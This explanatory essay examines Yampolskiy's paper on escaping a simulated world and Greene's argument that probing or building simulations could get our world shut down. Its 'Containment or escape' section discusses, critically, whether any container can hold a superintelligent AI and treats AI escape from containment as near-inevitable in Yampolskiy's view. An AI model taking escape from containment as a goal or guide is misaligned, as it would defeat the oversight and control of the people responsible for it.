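# Yampolskiy's "How to Hack the Simulation?" and the risk of being shut down

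## The simulation argument and attempts to test it

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world, ourselves included, is a computer simulation. In *How to Hack the Simulation?* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveys ways to escape a simulation. The philosopher Preston Greene warns in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (online 2018, in print 2020) that even looking for evidence that we live in one could end our world.

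Most of the academic interest in the hypothesis goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has acquired most of the technology that physical law allows. Such a civilization could use its computers to run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of its own history, or variations on it, with conscious people in them. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost every civilization at our level fails to become posthuman, most likely because it dies out; almost every posthuman civilization chooses to run few or no ancestor simulations; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

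### From a count of worlds to a probability

Bostrom's argument assumes a premise from the philosophy of mind that he calls substrate-independence, which holds that a mind does not have to run on a biological brain. On this view, a computer that reproduced the brain's workings in enough detail, perhaps at the level of individual synapses, would also have experiences. Bostrom takes this as given but grants that some philosophers dispute it. Anyone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious can reject the argument at this point, because on their view there are no simulated people to count.

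The argument also depends on computing power. Bostrom puts the work of one human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate that history in about a millionth of a second at most. The simulation needs so little computation because it only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong, not reproduce a whole universe. The simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through an electron microscope. If someone notices a mistake, they can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

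The rest is counting. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations and have the means, and *N* the average number of simulations that each of these runs. An ancestor simulation contains about as many people as the original history did, so for every person in an unsimulated history there are on average *pqN* people in simulated ones. The share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is therefore

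*pqN* / (*pqN* + 1).

If only one civilization in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand takes an interest, and each interested civilization runs a billion simulations, then *pqN* is 1,000 and simulated people still make up 99.9 per cent of the total. With *N* at a billion, their share falls below half only if *p* times *q* is less than one in a billion. The three-way choice arises because, when *N* is enormous, the share is close to 1 unless *p* or *q* is close to zero.

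Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. If you know that a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, then your degree of belief that you are simulated should be *x*. For example, if there were one unsimulated history and 999 simulated ones, all of the same size and all feeling the same from inside, the probability that yours is simulated would be 999 in 1,000. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of DNA that a known percentage of the population carries and that has no noticeable effects. Until you have your DNA sequenced, your degree of belief that you carry it should equal that percentage, even though carriers and non-carriers differ from one another in many unrelated ways. He also gives a betting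 argument. If everyone in the 1,000 histories bet on being simulated, 999 out of every 1,000 people would win.

The principle divides belief evenly among people, given a count of how many there are of each kind. It does not justify dividing belief evenly among hypotheses, so a lack of evidence is no reason to call the matter fifty-fifty. The principle also does not provide the count. Nobody knows *p* or *q*, and if either is close enough to zero, the 999 simulated histories do not exist.

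So the argument supports the three-way choice, not the simulation hypothesis alone. Bostrom still takes this view. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he holds that the argument is basically sound but does not show which of the alternatives is true. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a figure, partly because it would suggest false precision. However, *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in *Analysis*, cites him for a figure of about 20 per cent in 2005, and the philosopher David Chalmers for about 25 per cent in 2022. People often tell Bostrom that they accept the argument and that it is obvious which alternative is true, but they pick different ones. He thinks that many if not all of them are overconfident.

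### Probes

Some evidence bears on the simulation hypothesis only indirectly. For instance, if our civilization came close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, the extinction alternative would look less likely and the other two more likely. A more direct test is a probe, a physical experiment or observation meant to show whether our world is simulated. The standard example comes from *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, by the physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012).

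Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the world. To calculate how the strong nuclear force behaves, they replace continuous space-time with a lattice, a grid of separate points, and compute the fields there, in a volume not much larger than an atomic nucleus. Beane and colleagues ask what the inhabitants might notice if someone had simulated our whole universe in the same way, on a cubic grid, using an early, unrefined version of the method.

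On a cubic grid, travelling along an axis differs slightly from travelling along a diagonal, so the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum depends on its direction. At ordinary energies the difference is too small for any instrument to detect. Even a fairly coarse grid would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by only about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts. The effect grows as the particle's energy approaches a limit set by the grid's spacing, so the three physicists turn to cosmic rays, which include the most energetic particles anyone has observed. Standard physics already predicts a ceiling on the energy of these rays. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, explains that protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should collide with the faint radiation that fills space and lose energy. A grid would impose its own ceiling. If that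 were the ceiling astronomers observe, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

A clear cubic pattern would be strong evidence of a lattice, but not necessarily of a computer simulation. Physicists have considered grid-like models of space-time before, and Beane and colleagues add that a background field with a preferred direction could also make some directions differ from others. Finding no directional pattern would be much weaker evidence against a lattice. The energies of observed cosmic rays already imply that any such grid has a spacing no larger than about 10⁻²⁷ metres, and a much finer grid would be undetectable this way because collisions with background radiation would stop the rays from reaching the energies at which the grid affected them. The physicists also concede that programmers improve their methods, and that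 refinements now routine in their own field would mask most of the traces, so it seems unlikely that any but the very earliest simulations would show them. Bostrom is more critical, arguing that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be absurdly wasteful for simulators who only need to satisfy the people inside and could alter the instrument readings anyway.

Another test looks at soft errors, which are changes in stored data caused by stray particles striking a memory chip. Alexander (2018), in *A Type of Simulation Which Some Experimental Evidence Suggests We Don't Live*, supposes that each bit in our computers corresponds to a bit in the simulators' hardware. Particles in base reality, the world that is not itself simulated, could then flip our bits by striking theirs, and no shielding in our world would prevent it. Alexander applied this idea to figures from a 1996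 paper in an IBM journal. Researchers had run 864 memory modules on the second floor of a building for 4,671 hours and counted 24 soft errors. They then ran the same modules for 5,863 hours in a vault under about 20 metres of rock and counted none, compared with the roughly 30 expected at the earlier rate.

This result is evidence against one narrow kind of simulation, in which the hardware suffers such errors, its bits correspond one to one with bits in our computers, and simulated rock offers no protection. The test could not detect a simulation that used ordinary error correction. Even for the narrow kind, the result is not conclusive, since a count of zero over that period is compatible with a true underground rate of up to about a tenth of the rate above ground. Alexander notes that if errors had persisted in the vault, nobody could have told whether they came from outside the simulation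 or from some overlooked source in our world.

In the lattice work, Beane and colleagues drew on existing measurements and proposed a pattern to look for. In the soft-error work, the IBM researchers were testing how cosmic rays affect chips, and Alexander reinterpreted their figures 22 years later. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) overstates this work by describing it as two experiments performed to find out whether we are in a simulation.

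In the earlier count of worlds, a positive result would change the probability of being simulated much more than a negative one. Suppose that 10 of the 999 simulated histories are crude enough for a probe to expose, and that the probe never gives a false alarm. A positive result would leave only those 10, proving that the world is simulated. A negative result would rule them out, leaving 989 simulated histories and one unsimulated, and the probability of being simulated would drop by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

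Other physicists have tried to rule out the hypothesis by arguing that a simulation would require too many resources. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) considered three cases and concluded that no universe with our physics could feasibly run any of them, though one with very different physics might. The smallest case was a low-resolution Earth with just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. Edge and Brown (2026) replied in a commentary, which they summarize in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, that Bostrom's argument requires only convincing experiences, with physical detail supplied on demand. Vazza had already objected that a shared world in which people do physics would soon need the detailed model anyway. Yampolskiy's and Greene's papers don't depend on who is right, because their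 arguments require only a real possibility that we are simulated.

### Early worries about shutdown

Whoever runs a simulation can also stop it, as the people who first discussed the simulation argument recognized. Bostrom (2001), in a message titled *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, thought it likely that simulators would often end simulations when the people inside became posthuman, because the simulations would then need a lot of computing power. Bostrom (2001), in a draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, explains that simulated posthumans could build their own computers and run ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants might do the same, and that the computers in base reality would have to run all of them. Simulating even a single posthuman civilization might take too much computing power. If so, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.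 The published version of 2003 keeps this point.

On that assumption, being simulated is hardly better news than extinction. Bostrom concluded that the best hope would be the remaining alternative, that practically no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a catalogue of threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential, lists the shutdown of a simulation separately among the sudden disasters he calls "bangs". His recent remarks are milder. In the 2025 FAQ, he suggests that simulators could cap the computing power available to a simulated civilization, and that even if they ended the civilization, they would not necessarily end the individuals in it.

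In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) looks at simulators' motives besides cost. He argues that a decision should reflect a weighted average over all the worlds one might be living in, so even a modest chance of being simulated should affect it. Based on the simulations people make now, he guesses that most historical simulations might exist for entertainment and that many would be short and limited in extent. He imagines one that covers a single party at the turn of the millennium, staged for one visitor from the future. A simulated guest who wanted to go on existing should keep everyone amused and discourage anyone from leaving, and would have little reason to save for retirement. More generally, he advises living more for today, being entertaining, and keeping the famous people around you happy. Bostrom says in the FAQ that these considerations may be sound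 as far as they go, but that they are quite weak and that others partly offset them.

One passage in Hanson's essay comes close to Greene's later concern. If simulators tend to end a simulation once enough of its inhabitants become confident that they are simulated, then anyone who wants to live long might want to keep that confidence from spreading. But the simulators' own ancestors presumably included many people who said they were probably living in a simulation, so Hanson adds that a similar amount of such talk in a simulation should be harmless, and too little might even be a problem. In a message of 15 March, Hanson (2001) quotes Mark Walker, who agreed that this could be so but replied that it depends on what the simulators want. If they want to watch people who are unaware of the simulation, and they end simulations whose inhabitants find out, then we ought to act as if we were not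 in one.

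## Yampolskiy's paper on escaping a simulation

Hanson's advice is for simulated people who intend to stay in the simulation and keep the simulators interested, whereas Yampolskiy asks whether they could escape. He put a first draft of his paper online on 26 October 2022, and the podcast London Futurists lists it under its original title, *How to Hack the Simulation?* In January 2023 he updated a version on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, titled *Hacking the Simulation: From the Red Pill to the Red Team*. The title refers to the red pill that wakes people from a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*, and to red teams, which attack computer systems to find their weak points. *Seeds of Science*, a journal that specializes in speculative work, published the paper as *How to Escape From the Simulation*. Its editors explained in a call for reviewers, also titled *How to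 Escape from the Simulation*, that a network of volunteers reviews each article by voting and commenting.

In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy (2022) asks whether generally intelligent agents in a virtual environment could break out of it. He treats this as a computer security question and does not assess the evidence for or against the simulation hypothesis.

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy put the probability that we live in a simulation close to 100 per cent. Chace, in *Roman Yampolskiy*, reports some of his reasons. Observation affects the outcome of quantum experiments, which reminds Yampolskiy of video games that draw only the scenery a player is looking at. Evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve by variation and selection, stop working well after a week or two, so he suspects that complex agents need an engineer.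 He also thinks consciousness would be less puzzling if we were players in a simulation. These are weak grounds for near-certainty. The point about algorithms, for example, compares a fortnight on a computer with billions of years of evolution across a planet. Wood (2023), in *Bursting out of Confinement*, is sympathetic to Yampolskiy's paper but finds this way of arguing no better than using God to fill the gaps in science.

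### Reasons for wanting to leave

Yampolskiy expects base reality to offer more computing power and better knowledge, including answers to questions about our origins and purpose. People who reached it might gain immortality, unlimited wealth and safety from existential risks, including the risk that the simulators shut us down unprovoked. With the source code of our world, they might be able to remove suffering from it. Even if they couldn't, he would still regard escape as an individual's right. He thinks a simulation that experiments on conscious beings is unethical, and that its subjects should be free to withdraw. Escape would also prove the simulation hypothesis.

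Yampolskiy also calls escape a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that would be useful to an intelligent agent whatever else it wanted. He argues that people in an unreal world would need access to the real one to understand what their final goals should be. Much of this assumes that base reality is better than our world, but he grants in his conclusion that it might be worse, for instance if somebody designed our world for our well-being.

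He also argues that anyone who takes the simulation hypothesis seriously should take escape equally seriously, but this doesn't follow. As he points out himself, the probability that we are simulated is only an upper limit on the probability that we can escape, which is likely a lot lower. His main reason for hope is that most known software has bugs.

### What counts as escape

Yampolskiy describes escape as a series of stages. At first the agents do not know that they are in a simulation. Then they begin to suspect it, and may have testable evidence. They look for a consistent glitch and exploit it to learn about the world outside. They might even obtain the source code of their world and of themselves, which would let them change parts of it. Next they pass information out and start dealing with the simulators. Finally they move their minds into a machine or body outside, where they might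 gain some control over that world and the simulators.

Anyone who has read Bostrom and half believed him has already begun to escape, at the low end of this scale, so we learn very little about the late stages from evidence that people can reach the early ones. Yampolskiy illustrates the move into an outside body with two real cases, a goldfish that steered a vehicle on land and a Lego robot that ran on a copy of the wiring between a roundworm's 302 neurons. But both animals had outside help, since humans built the vehicle and the robot, and neither had tried to leave. Escapees might also misjudge how far they had got, because if simulations are nested, they could break out of one into another without being able to tell.

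How hard a simulation is to escape depends partly on its purpose. If the simulators are holding or testing dangerous agents, Yampolskiy expects several layers of security. He expects much less if they want entertainment, and not much more than that if they are doing science or exploring history. The simulation could also be an escape game, built to see who gets out. He also distinguishes simulations that contain only simulated people from those that immerse outsiders, as virtual reality does. A shutdown might return an immersed outsider to base reality, but people who are themselves software would need some other way out. Yampolskiy offers no way to test which purpose our own simulation has, so we can't use these distinctions to estimate how secure it is.

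### The routes he surveys

The survey leaves out meditation, drugs, magic and religion, and covers only escape methods that resemble attacks on computer systems. Even so, many of its sources are stories and blog posts.

Yampolskiy thinks the easiest way out would be to get help from someone outside the simulation. One plan, from a 2017 Medium post by Lorenzo Barberis Canonico, has four steps: convince the simulators to talk to us, find a way of communicating, find a reason for them to want us in their world, and let them work out how to get us there. These steps mostly restate the problem, and Yampolskiy admits that we know nothing about social life outside, have no device for communicating with anyone there, and probably don't know the language.

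The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined such an escape in a 1988 book. Intelligent patterns in a computer simulation notice that the rules of their world occasionally fail, because the computer's memory is overheating. These failures are much like the soft errors that Alexander later looked for. The patterns use them to map part of the computer, then arrange themselves into a written message on the programmer's screen. The programmer befriends them and eventually gives them cameras, microphones and a body that moves.

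Other proposals aim only to attract the simulators' attention. In a 2016 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Eliott Edge suggests building a monument to mark our realization that we are simulated. It could be a black and white monolith representing binary code, or a large statue of Morpheus from *The Matrix*. Edge concedes that perhaps nothing would happen.

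A third approach is to overload the simulators' hardware. In a blog post, Murat Demirbas supposes that their system saves money by packing inactive people onto the same machine. If 100 million people closed their eyes and thought of nothing, they might all end up on one machine. If they then became very active at once, the machine might run short of resources and start skipping its checks. The post is dated 1 April 2019, so it may simply have been a joke. Yampolskiy thinks the date was chosen for deniability, and remarks that some very smart people will publish on escape only when they can deny being serious.

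The writer Gwern Branwen gives a more careful version of this argument. There is no general method for working out what a program does without running it, so people inside a simulation could force the simulators to spend computing power by running every possible program in turn. But the simulators could easily respond by running our world more slowly, which we would not notice, or by limiting the computing power available to us, as Bostrom suggests in his FAQ.

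Nested simulations offer another route. In a further post, Canonico proposes building a replica of our universe, putting an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) inside it, watching it escape and copying its method. At best this would show how to leave a simulation that humans had built, which might have little in common with ours. In *Scientific American*, Caleb Scharf describes a cruder use of nesting, adding layers until the outermost computer runs out of memory and crashes. Bostrom had worried that simulators would shut us down because nested simulations would use too much computing power. Scharf's method aims to cause a crash, which Yampolskiy acknowledges would be the ultimate existential risk.

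The last group of routes would exploit quantum effects, and Yampolskiy bases his own plan on them. For example, someone might combine several strange but well-established phenomena, such as entanglement and tunnelling, into a sequence that does something the simulators did not intend.

Besides these proposals, Yampolskiy quotes long passages of fiction. In a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a simulated humanity decides not to probe for bugs, for fear of accidentally shutting itself down, and studies the simulators' psychology instead. The only example of an escape without outside help is an anonymous 2014 post on an internet forum. Yampolskiy also quotes a second piece dated 1 April, by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI draws a person's consciousness into a simulation by making many copies of it. Stories like these can suggest possibilities, but they don't show that an escape would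 work, because the writer decides whether it does.

### Super Mario World

Yampolskiy's main real-world example is *Super Mario World*, a Nintendo game from 1990. Players have found ways to reprogram it while it runs, using only the controls. Masterjun (2014) describes an early case in *Submission #4156*, which was prepared on an emulator (a program that imitates the console) and then played back by a machine that fed in the button presses. Masterjun arranged the game's moving objects so that a glitch made the console treat controller input as program code.

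In 2016 a player known as SethBling did something similar by hand. Hackaday's *Hacking Flappy Bird by Playing Mario* (2016) describes the steps. He used one glitch to put Mario into an undefined state and another to stop the game's timer. Then he moved Mario to an exact pixel and dropped a mushroom, which made the game write Mario's horizontal position into memory as a number. By repeating this at different positions, he could write a program one byte at a time. Finding the right pixel by eye was tedious, so he used his first few bytes to make the coin counter display Mario's position. He then added a small program that let him enter bytes more easily by spin-jumping. After about an hour, the console was running a basic version of the game *Flappy Bird*.

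A year later, SethBling and Cooper Harasyn installed a hex editor, a tool for viewing and changing memory directly, on an unmodified cartridge. According to Hackaday's *Super Mario World Jailbreak Requires No External Hardware* (2017), this took two adapters, three controllers, clamps to hold buttons down and about an hour of delicate play. The editor then stayed in a saved game, where it let players finish a level whenever they liked or install new code that gave Mario telekinesis.

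Yampolskiy infers that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could discover this hack and carry it out from inside the game, since Mario's own movements wrote the code. He adds the condition that Mario's actions must write to the same places in memory as the controllers' actions. It is doubtful that this condition holds, because SethBling set some of the values he needed by holding down buttons on extra controllers, and those buttons do not correspond to anything Mario does.

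The analogy is weaker still when it comes to knowledge, because the players knew the machine from outside. The website TASVideos, which documents tricks of this kind, recommends a script that displays positions, speeds and timers, and some of the tricks require an emulator that advances the game one frame at a time. Masterjun thanks another player for help with assembly code, a low-level language for writing processor instructions. Without any of this help, Mario would have to work out from the behaviour of blocks and turtles that his position is a number, that the number sits in memory, and that the console might run it as an instruction.

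Yampolskiy cites research suggesting how hard this would be. Scientists applied the standard methods of their field to an old Atari games system running titles such as *Donkey Kong* and learned very little about how it worked, even though they could examine the hardware, which Mario could not. Even a successful Mario would only have rewritten his own world, because the new code still ran inside the console. That puts him at a middle stage of Yampolskiy's scale, well short of contact with the players.

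Yampolskiy also prints some of the players' instructions next to an ancient spell that involves the blood of a lion cub. A game hack can fail if Mario is a single pixel out of place, and Yampolskiy suggests that spells might fail because equally exact details are missing, even if they once corresponded to real hacks. But this explanation would fit any failed spell, so it is no reason to think that any of them ever worked.

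### The "actionable plan"

Nobody can read or edit the source code of our world, and nobody knows whether attempts to reach the simulators have had any effect. Yampolskiy therefore recommends studying physics at the smallest scale. Researchers would collect quantum effects that might be exploitable, then try to combine them and reproduce them in larger objects. On this view, every new quantum experiment is in a sense an attempt to hack the simulation. AI already helps design these experiments, and Yampolskiy hopes that a superintelligent AI could eventually find a way out that we would miss. He would want very strong evidence that we are in a simulation before asking it to break us out.

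The plan includes no specific experiment and no result that would count as progress towards escape. It also depends on treating quantum phenomena as glitches. In *Super Mario World*, players can recognize a glitch because they know roughly how the game is supposed to behave. Quantum theory predicts entanglement and tunnelling. They seem odd compared with everyday experience, but that does not make them errors in the program. Wood also doubts that they are glitches, and prefers an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the supposed oddities need no such explanation. Yampolskiy has not changed his mind. When Fridman suggested in 2024 that physics would be the way to hack the simulation, Yampolskiy answered that it would definitely be quantum physics.

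Yampolskiy also lists things that have had no visible effect. Learning about the simulation hypothesis has not ended the world, a point he also uses in his brief remarks on shutdown. Prayer has produced no measurable result, and cruelty has not prompted the simulators to step in. Neither Bitcoin mining nor the Large Hadron Collider has overloaded the simulation's hardware. Travelling somewhere on impulse turns up nothing unexpected, and nothing happens to people who announce that they no longer consent to being in a simulation. Few of these were designed as tests, and we would expect all of these results if there were no simulation.

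### Containment or escape

The paper's central argument connects escape with AI containment, which means keeping an AI system in a closed environment so that it cannot affect the world outside. If we live in a simulation, then any AI that we build and confine is inside two containers, ours and the simulators'. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Either some container can hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, or none can.
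2. If we are simulated, our simulation is a container around any AI we build.
3. If no container can hold such an AI, then it can get out of the simulation, and it can help us out too.
4. So either AI can be contained, or we can escape with its help.

Yampolskiy adds that, according to the research on containment, no container will hold in the long run, and he concludes that escape from the simulation should be possible. If escape turns out to be impossible, then at least one container works, which would be encouraging for AI safety.

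The conclusion holds only if we are simulated, a question Yampolskiy set aside at the start. In base reality there would be nothing to escape from, and AI might be uncontainable anyway. He also overstates the result when he writes in a heading that containment "XOR" escape must be possible, which means one or the other but not both. Both could be possible, because our simulators might have been careless while a more careful builder could contain an AI.

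A more serious problem is that the research does not show that every container must fail. It covers only containers that humans might build for something cleverer than themselves. Even if all of those would fail, others might hold, and a simulation of our whole world is very unlike anything humans have built. Similarly, if we could never get out, that would not show that humans can build a container that works, because the simulators' container might work only because of resources that we will never have. Yampolskiy recognizes part of this when he allows that some simulations may have a way out even if no method works on all of them.

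A reader on the forum LessWrong made a related objection below the announcement of the journal version, Yampolskiy's *How to Escape From the Simulation*. People build AI containers that let information in and out, because they want useful work from the AI. The reader says that nobody has considered a container with no input from outside. Our world, by contrast, looks self-consistent, with no sign of interference. This matters because the escape routes Yampolskiy considers easiest depend on contact with someone outside. He told Fridman that merely observing a contained system opens a channel of communication. If so, simulators who watch us could be open to persuasion, but we have no evidence that any are watching, and we would get no reply from which to learn what had persuaded them.

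People worry about containing a superintelligent AI because it would be smarter than its keepers. Our simulators, however, would probably be smarter than us, so Chace doubts that escaping a simulation is like an AI escaping human control. Yampolskiy concedes in the paper that a higher intelligence may be able to contain a lower one but not vice versa, so smarter-than-human simulators might succeed where we would fail. He repeated this to Fridman in 2024, saying that if the simulators are much smarter than us and than any superintelligence we create, they can probably contain us, at least for some time.

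After that concession, the failure of human-built containers no longer gives much support to the claim that we could escape. Yampolskiy replies that our AI might improve until it overtook the simulators, or that they might not have bothered with much security. Either is possible, but an AI inside the simulation would have to overtake them using only the computing power they supply. Chace mentions that Yampolskiy is also optimistic because the simulators have to stop every attempt, while we need to succeed only once. However, Chace adds that they might be able to rewind our world to a point before the attempt, so one success might not be enough.

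Even an AI that could escape the simulation would not necessarily take us with it. Yampolskiy writes that it "can help break us out", which leaves open whether it would choose to. His own view of superintelligence gives us little reason to expect that it would. He told Fridman that he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if we create it, and that the only way to win is not to play. Asked about the meaning of life, he answered that we are in a simulation and the test is whether we will be "dumb enough to create super-intelligence and release it".

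## Greene's argument that simulation science could end our world

Yampolskiy looks for ways out of a simulation. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, considers two more modest activities: building our own ancestor simulations, and using probes to find out whether we live in one. He argues that either could lead the simulators to end our world. Our own simulations might use too much of the simulators' computing power, and a successful probe might spoil their research.

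### Building ancestor simulations

Bostrom had already warned that the computers in base reality would have to run any simulations we built, and that the simulators might shut us down to avoid the extra computation. Greene adds reasons they might prefer shutdown to other remedies.

Greene asks us to imagine using a computer to simulate ourselves working at that same computer. The simulated computer would run its own simulation, which would contain another computer, and so on, so the program would never finish. He calls this the hanging problem. Even without an infinite loop, a simulation containing a machine like the simulators' own would use so much capacity that they could not run many at once. Today, people usually terminate a program that loops forever or exhausts its memory, and Greene suggests that simulators might do the same.

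The simulators could instead alter the simulation, perhaps by changing its physics so that simulation computers do not work, or its people so that they do not want to build any. Greene thinks this would often defeat the simulation's purpose, because many simulators might be researching how history could have gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, for instance, they would simulate the period many times from different starting conditions and look for trends. Changing physics or psychology could make the results useless, which Greene calls the relevance problem. Someone who only wanted to experience the war would need one or a few simulations. Since people now use simulations for both research and entertainment, and research needs many more runs, Greene assumes that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in an entertainment one.

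This assumption is shaky. A popular game runs on millions of machines, so entertainment might account for most of the runs. Greene also does not discuss whether the simulators could run our world more slowly, which would leave the data intact. The longer wait for results might be reason enough to terminate us, but the simulators would not have to choose between termination and bad data.

A user of Philosophy Stack Exchange questions whether nested simulations add any load. If the simulators already compute our universe exactly, rearranging some of its matter into a computer makes no extra work for them. This is right if an atom takes as much computing power to simulate in a rock as in a processor. But Bostrom's simulators save computing power by leaving out whatever nobody is looking at, and they could not easily leave out the workings of a computer full of simulated minds. Their load would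 rise, though never above what it would take to compute all our matter in full. Nesting could therefore require more computing power than the simulators have, but not an unlimited amount, contrary to Greene's suggestion.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024, published in a journal in 2025) also bears on the hanging problem. Wolpert models a universe as a computer plus its surroundings. He proves that the computer could work out the future state of the whole universe, itself included, if it can run any program and a program can calculate how the universe evolves. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a program work with a complete description of itself. For any future moment, some program will calculate the state of everything at that moment and then halt, but the answer always arrives after the moment has passed.

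One of Wolpert's examples shows how this avoids the regress. A computer takes in the initial state of everything outside it, stops interacting with the outside, and counts until the chosen moment. Because it has only counted, it can easily record its own state at that moment. It then calculates the state of the rest of the universe at that same moment and adds it to the record. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, but he also describes a computer that calculates continuously and produces a series of such records, each finished after the moment it describes.

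So a simulation that includes its own computer can finish if the simulators want only a finite stretch of history. This solves the hanging problem in its strict form but leaves the practical problem. Wolpert assumes that the computer can always get more memory, and he does not work out how much time or memory self-simulation would take. Greene's simulators would be short of both. Wolpert also concludes that deeper levels of simulation need not be computationally weaker than those above them, and the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) presents this as an answer to people who think that chains of simulations must end. But this conclusion is about what the deeper levels could compute given enough time, and in Wolpert's own account of self-simulation, some nested copies run more slowly than others.

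We might try to make nested simulations safer by programming ours to stop before their inhabitants started any of their own. Greene points out that this would be evidence that our simulators had done the same to us. If we allowed a fixed number of levels instead, ours might be the last. A civilization about to run ancestor simulations has also survived long enough to do it and evidently wants to, which nearly rules out Bostrom's other two alternatives. It would therefore have the strongest reason to think it was simulated just when being simulated was most dangerous.

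### Margaret's program

Greene uses an imaginary computer scientist called Margaret to work out what someone in this position should do. Margaret has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life, with varied initial conditions and chance events. Each takes a few seconds to run, but the simulated Margaret inside cannot tell it from real life. To prevent nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. Otherwise it lets her live out a natural lifespan. Margaret would find the results immensely rewarding, but if she is already in one of these simulations, running the program will end her life. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

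| | Margaret is not simulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

Now that Margaret has finished the program, she can be sure that the original, unsimulated Margaret finished it too. Either she is the original, or she exists only because the original finished the program and ran it. She doesn't know whether the original ran it, but her own decision is evidence, because the original had the same reasons for and against and so probably made the same choice. There are millions of simulated Margarets if the original ran the program, and none if she didn't.

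According to evidential decision theory, the value of an act is how well you would expect things to go if you learned that you had done it. Suppose running the program would make it 99 per cent likely that Margaret is simulated. The expected value of running it is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98. Refraining is worth 0, so on this theory she should refrain.

Causal decision theory considers what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probability of an outcome has to depend on the act causally, not merely evidentially. Margaret's decision cannot cause her to be simulated, because she already either is or isn't. She should therefore use the unconditional probability *p*, given everything she now believes, that running the program would terminate her. The expected value of running the program is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1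 − 2*p*, so she should run it if *p* is below 0.5 and refrain if it is above.

*p* changes as she makes up her mind, so the calculation favours whichever option she is leaning against. Suppose that refraining would leave a 1 per cent chance that she is simulated. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will run the program, *p* is about 0.89 and running it has an expected value of about −0.78, so she should refrain. But once she is 90 per cent sure that she will refrain, *p* falls to about 0.11 and the expected value of running the program rises to about +0.78.

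Philosophers disagree about whether this instability is a problem for causal decision theory. Greene expects that some of the theory's defenders, such as Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, would say that it recommends neither option. He compares the case to the philosopher Andy Egan's example of a man who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The man would like to be rid of them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he does not want to die. Greene thinks it is intuitively irrational for Margaret to run the program, as others have said about pressing the button. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends the theory against a similar example of Egan's and denies that instability is a problem for it. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, sees a problem but argues that any plausible stable theory must give up the principle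 that you should prefer an option now if you would prefer it however some uncertain question turned out.

Greene assumed that the results are as good as death is bad, which he admits is unrealistic. If, more realistically, death is 1,000 times as bad as the results are good, the value of running the program is (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is negative unless *p* is below about one in a thousand. In the example above, *p* is 1 per cent even when Margaret is certain that she will refrain, so running the program is worth about −9. Under both theories, she should then refrain, and the instability disappears.

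Greene also concludes that if Margaret expects to refrain, for reasons the original Margaret would share, then the original probably refrained too, in which case there are no simulations for her to be in. People who would refrain therefore have some reason to think they are not simulated. Margaret also had little reason to write the program if she was never going to use it.

### From Margaret to us

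Greene thinks that a civilization able to build ancestor simulations should start from Margaret's reasoning. Margaret knows what would happen to her if she ran the program in a simulation, whereas we do not know how our simulators would respond. Greene argues that this difference matters little because of his scientific-conduct premise, that it is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it would destroy us is extremely small. His example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Some members of the public feared that its collisions would create dangerous microscopic black holes, but a safety group concluded that they posed no threat. Greene says that if the group had found a 1 per cent chance of disaster, or perhaps even 0.001 per cent, going ahead would have been justified only if the rewards were extreme and physicists had proved that safer research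 could not bring similar benefits.

The premise is reasonable but leaves open how small a chance is small enough. It is also harder to apply to simulators than to the collider, because physicists could check the fear of black holes against known physics, while we have nothing comparable for estimating how simulators behave.

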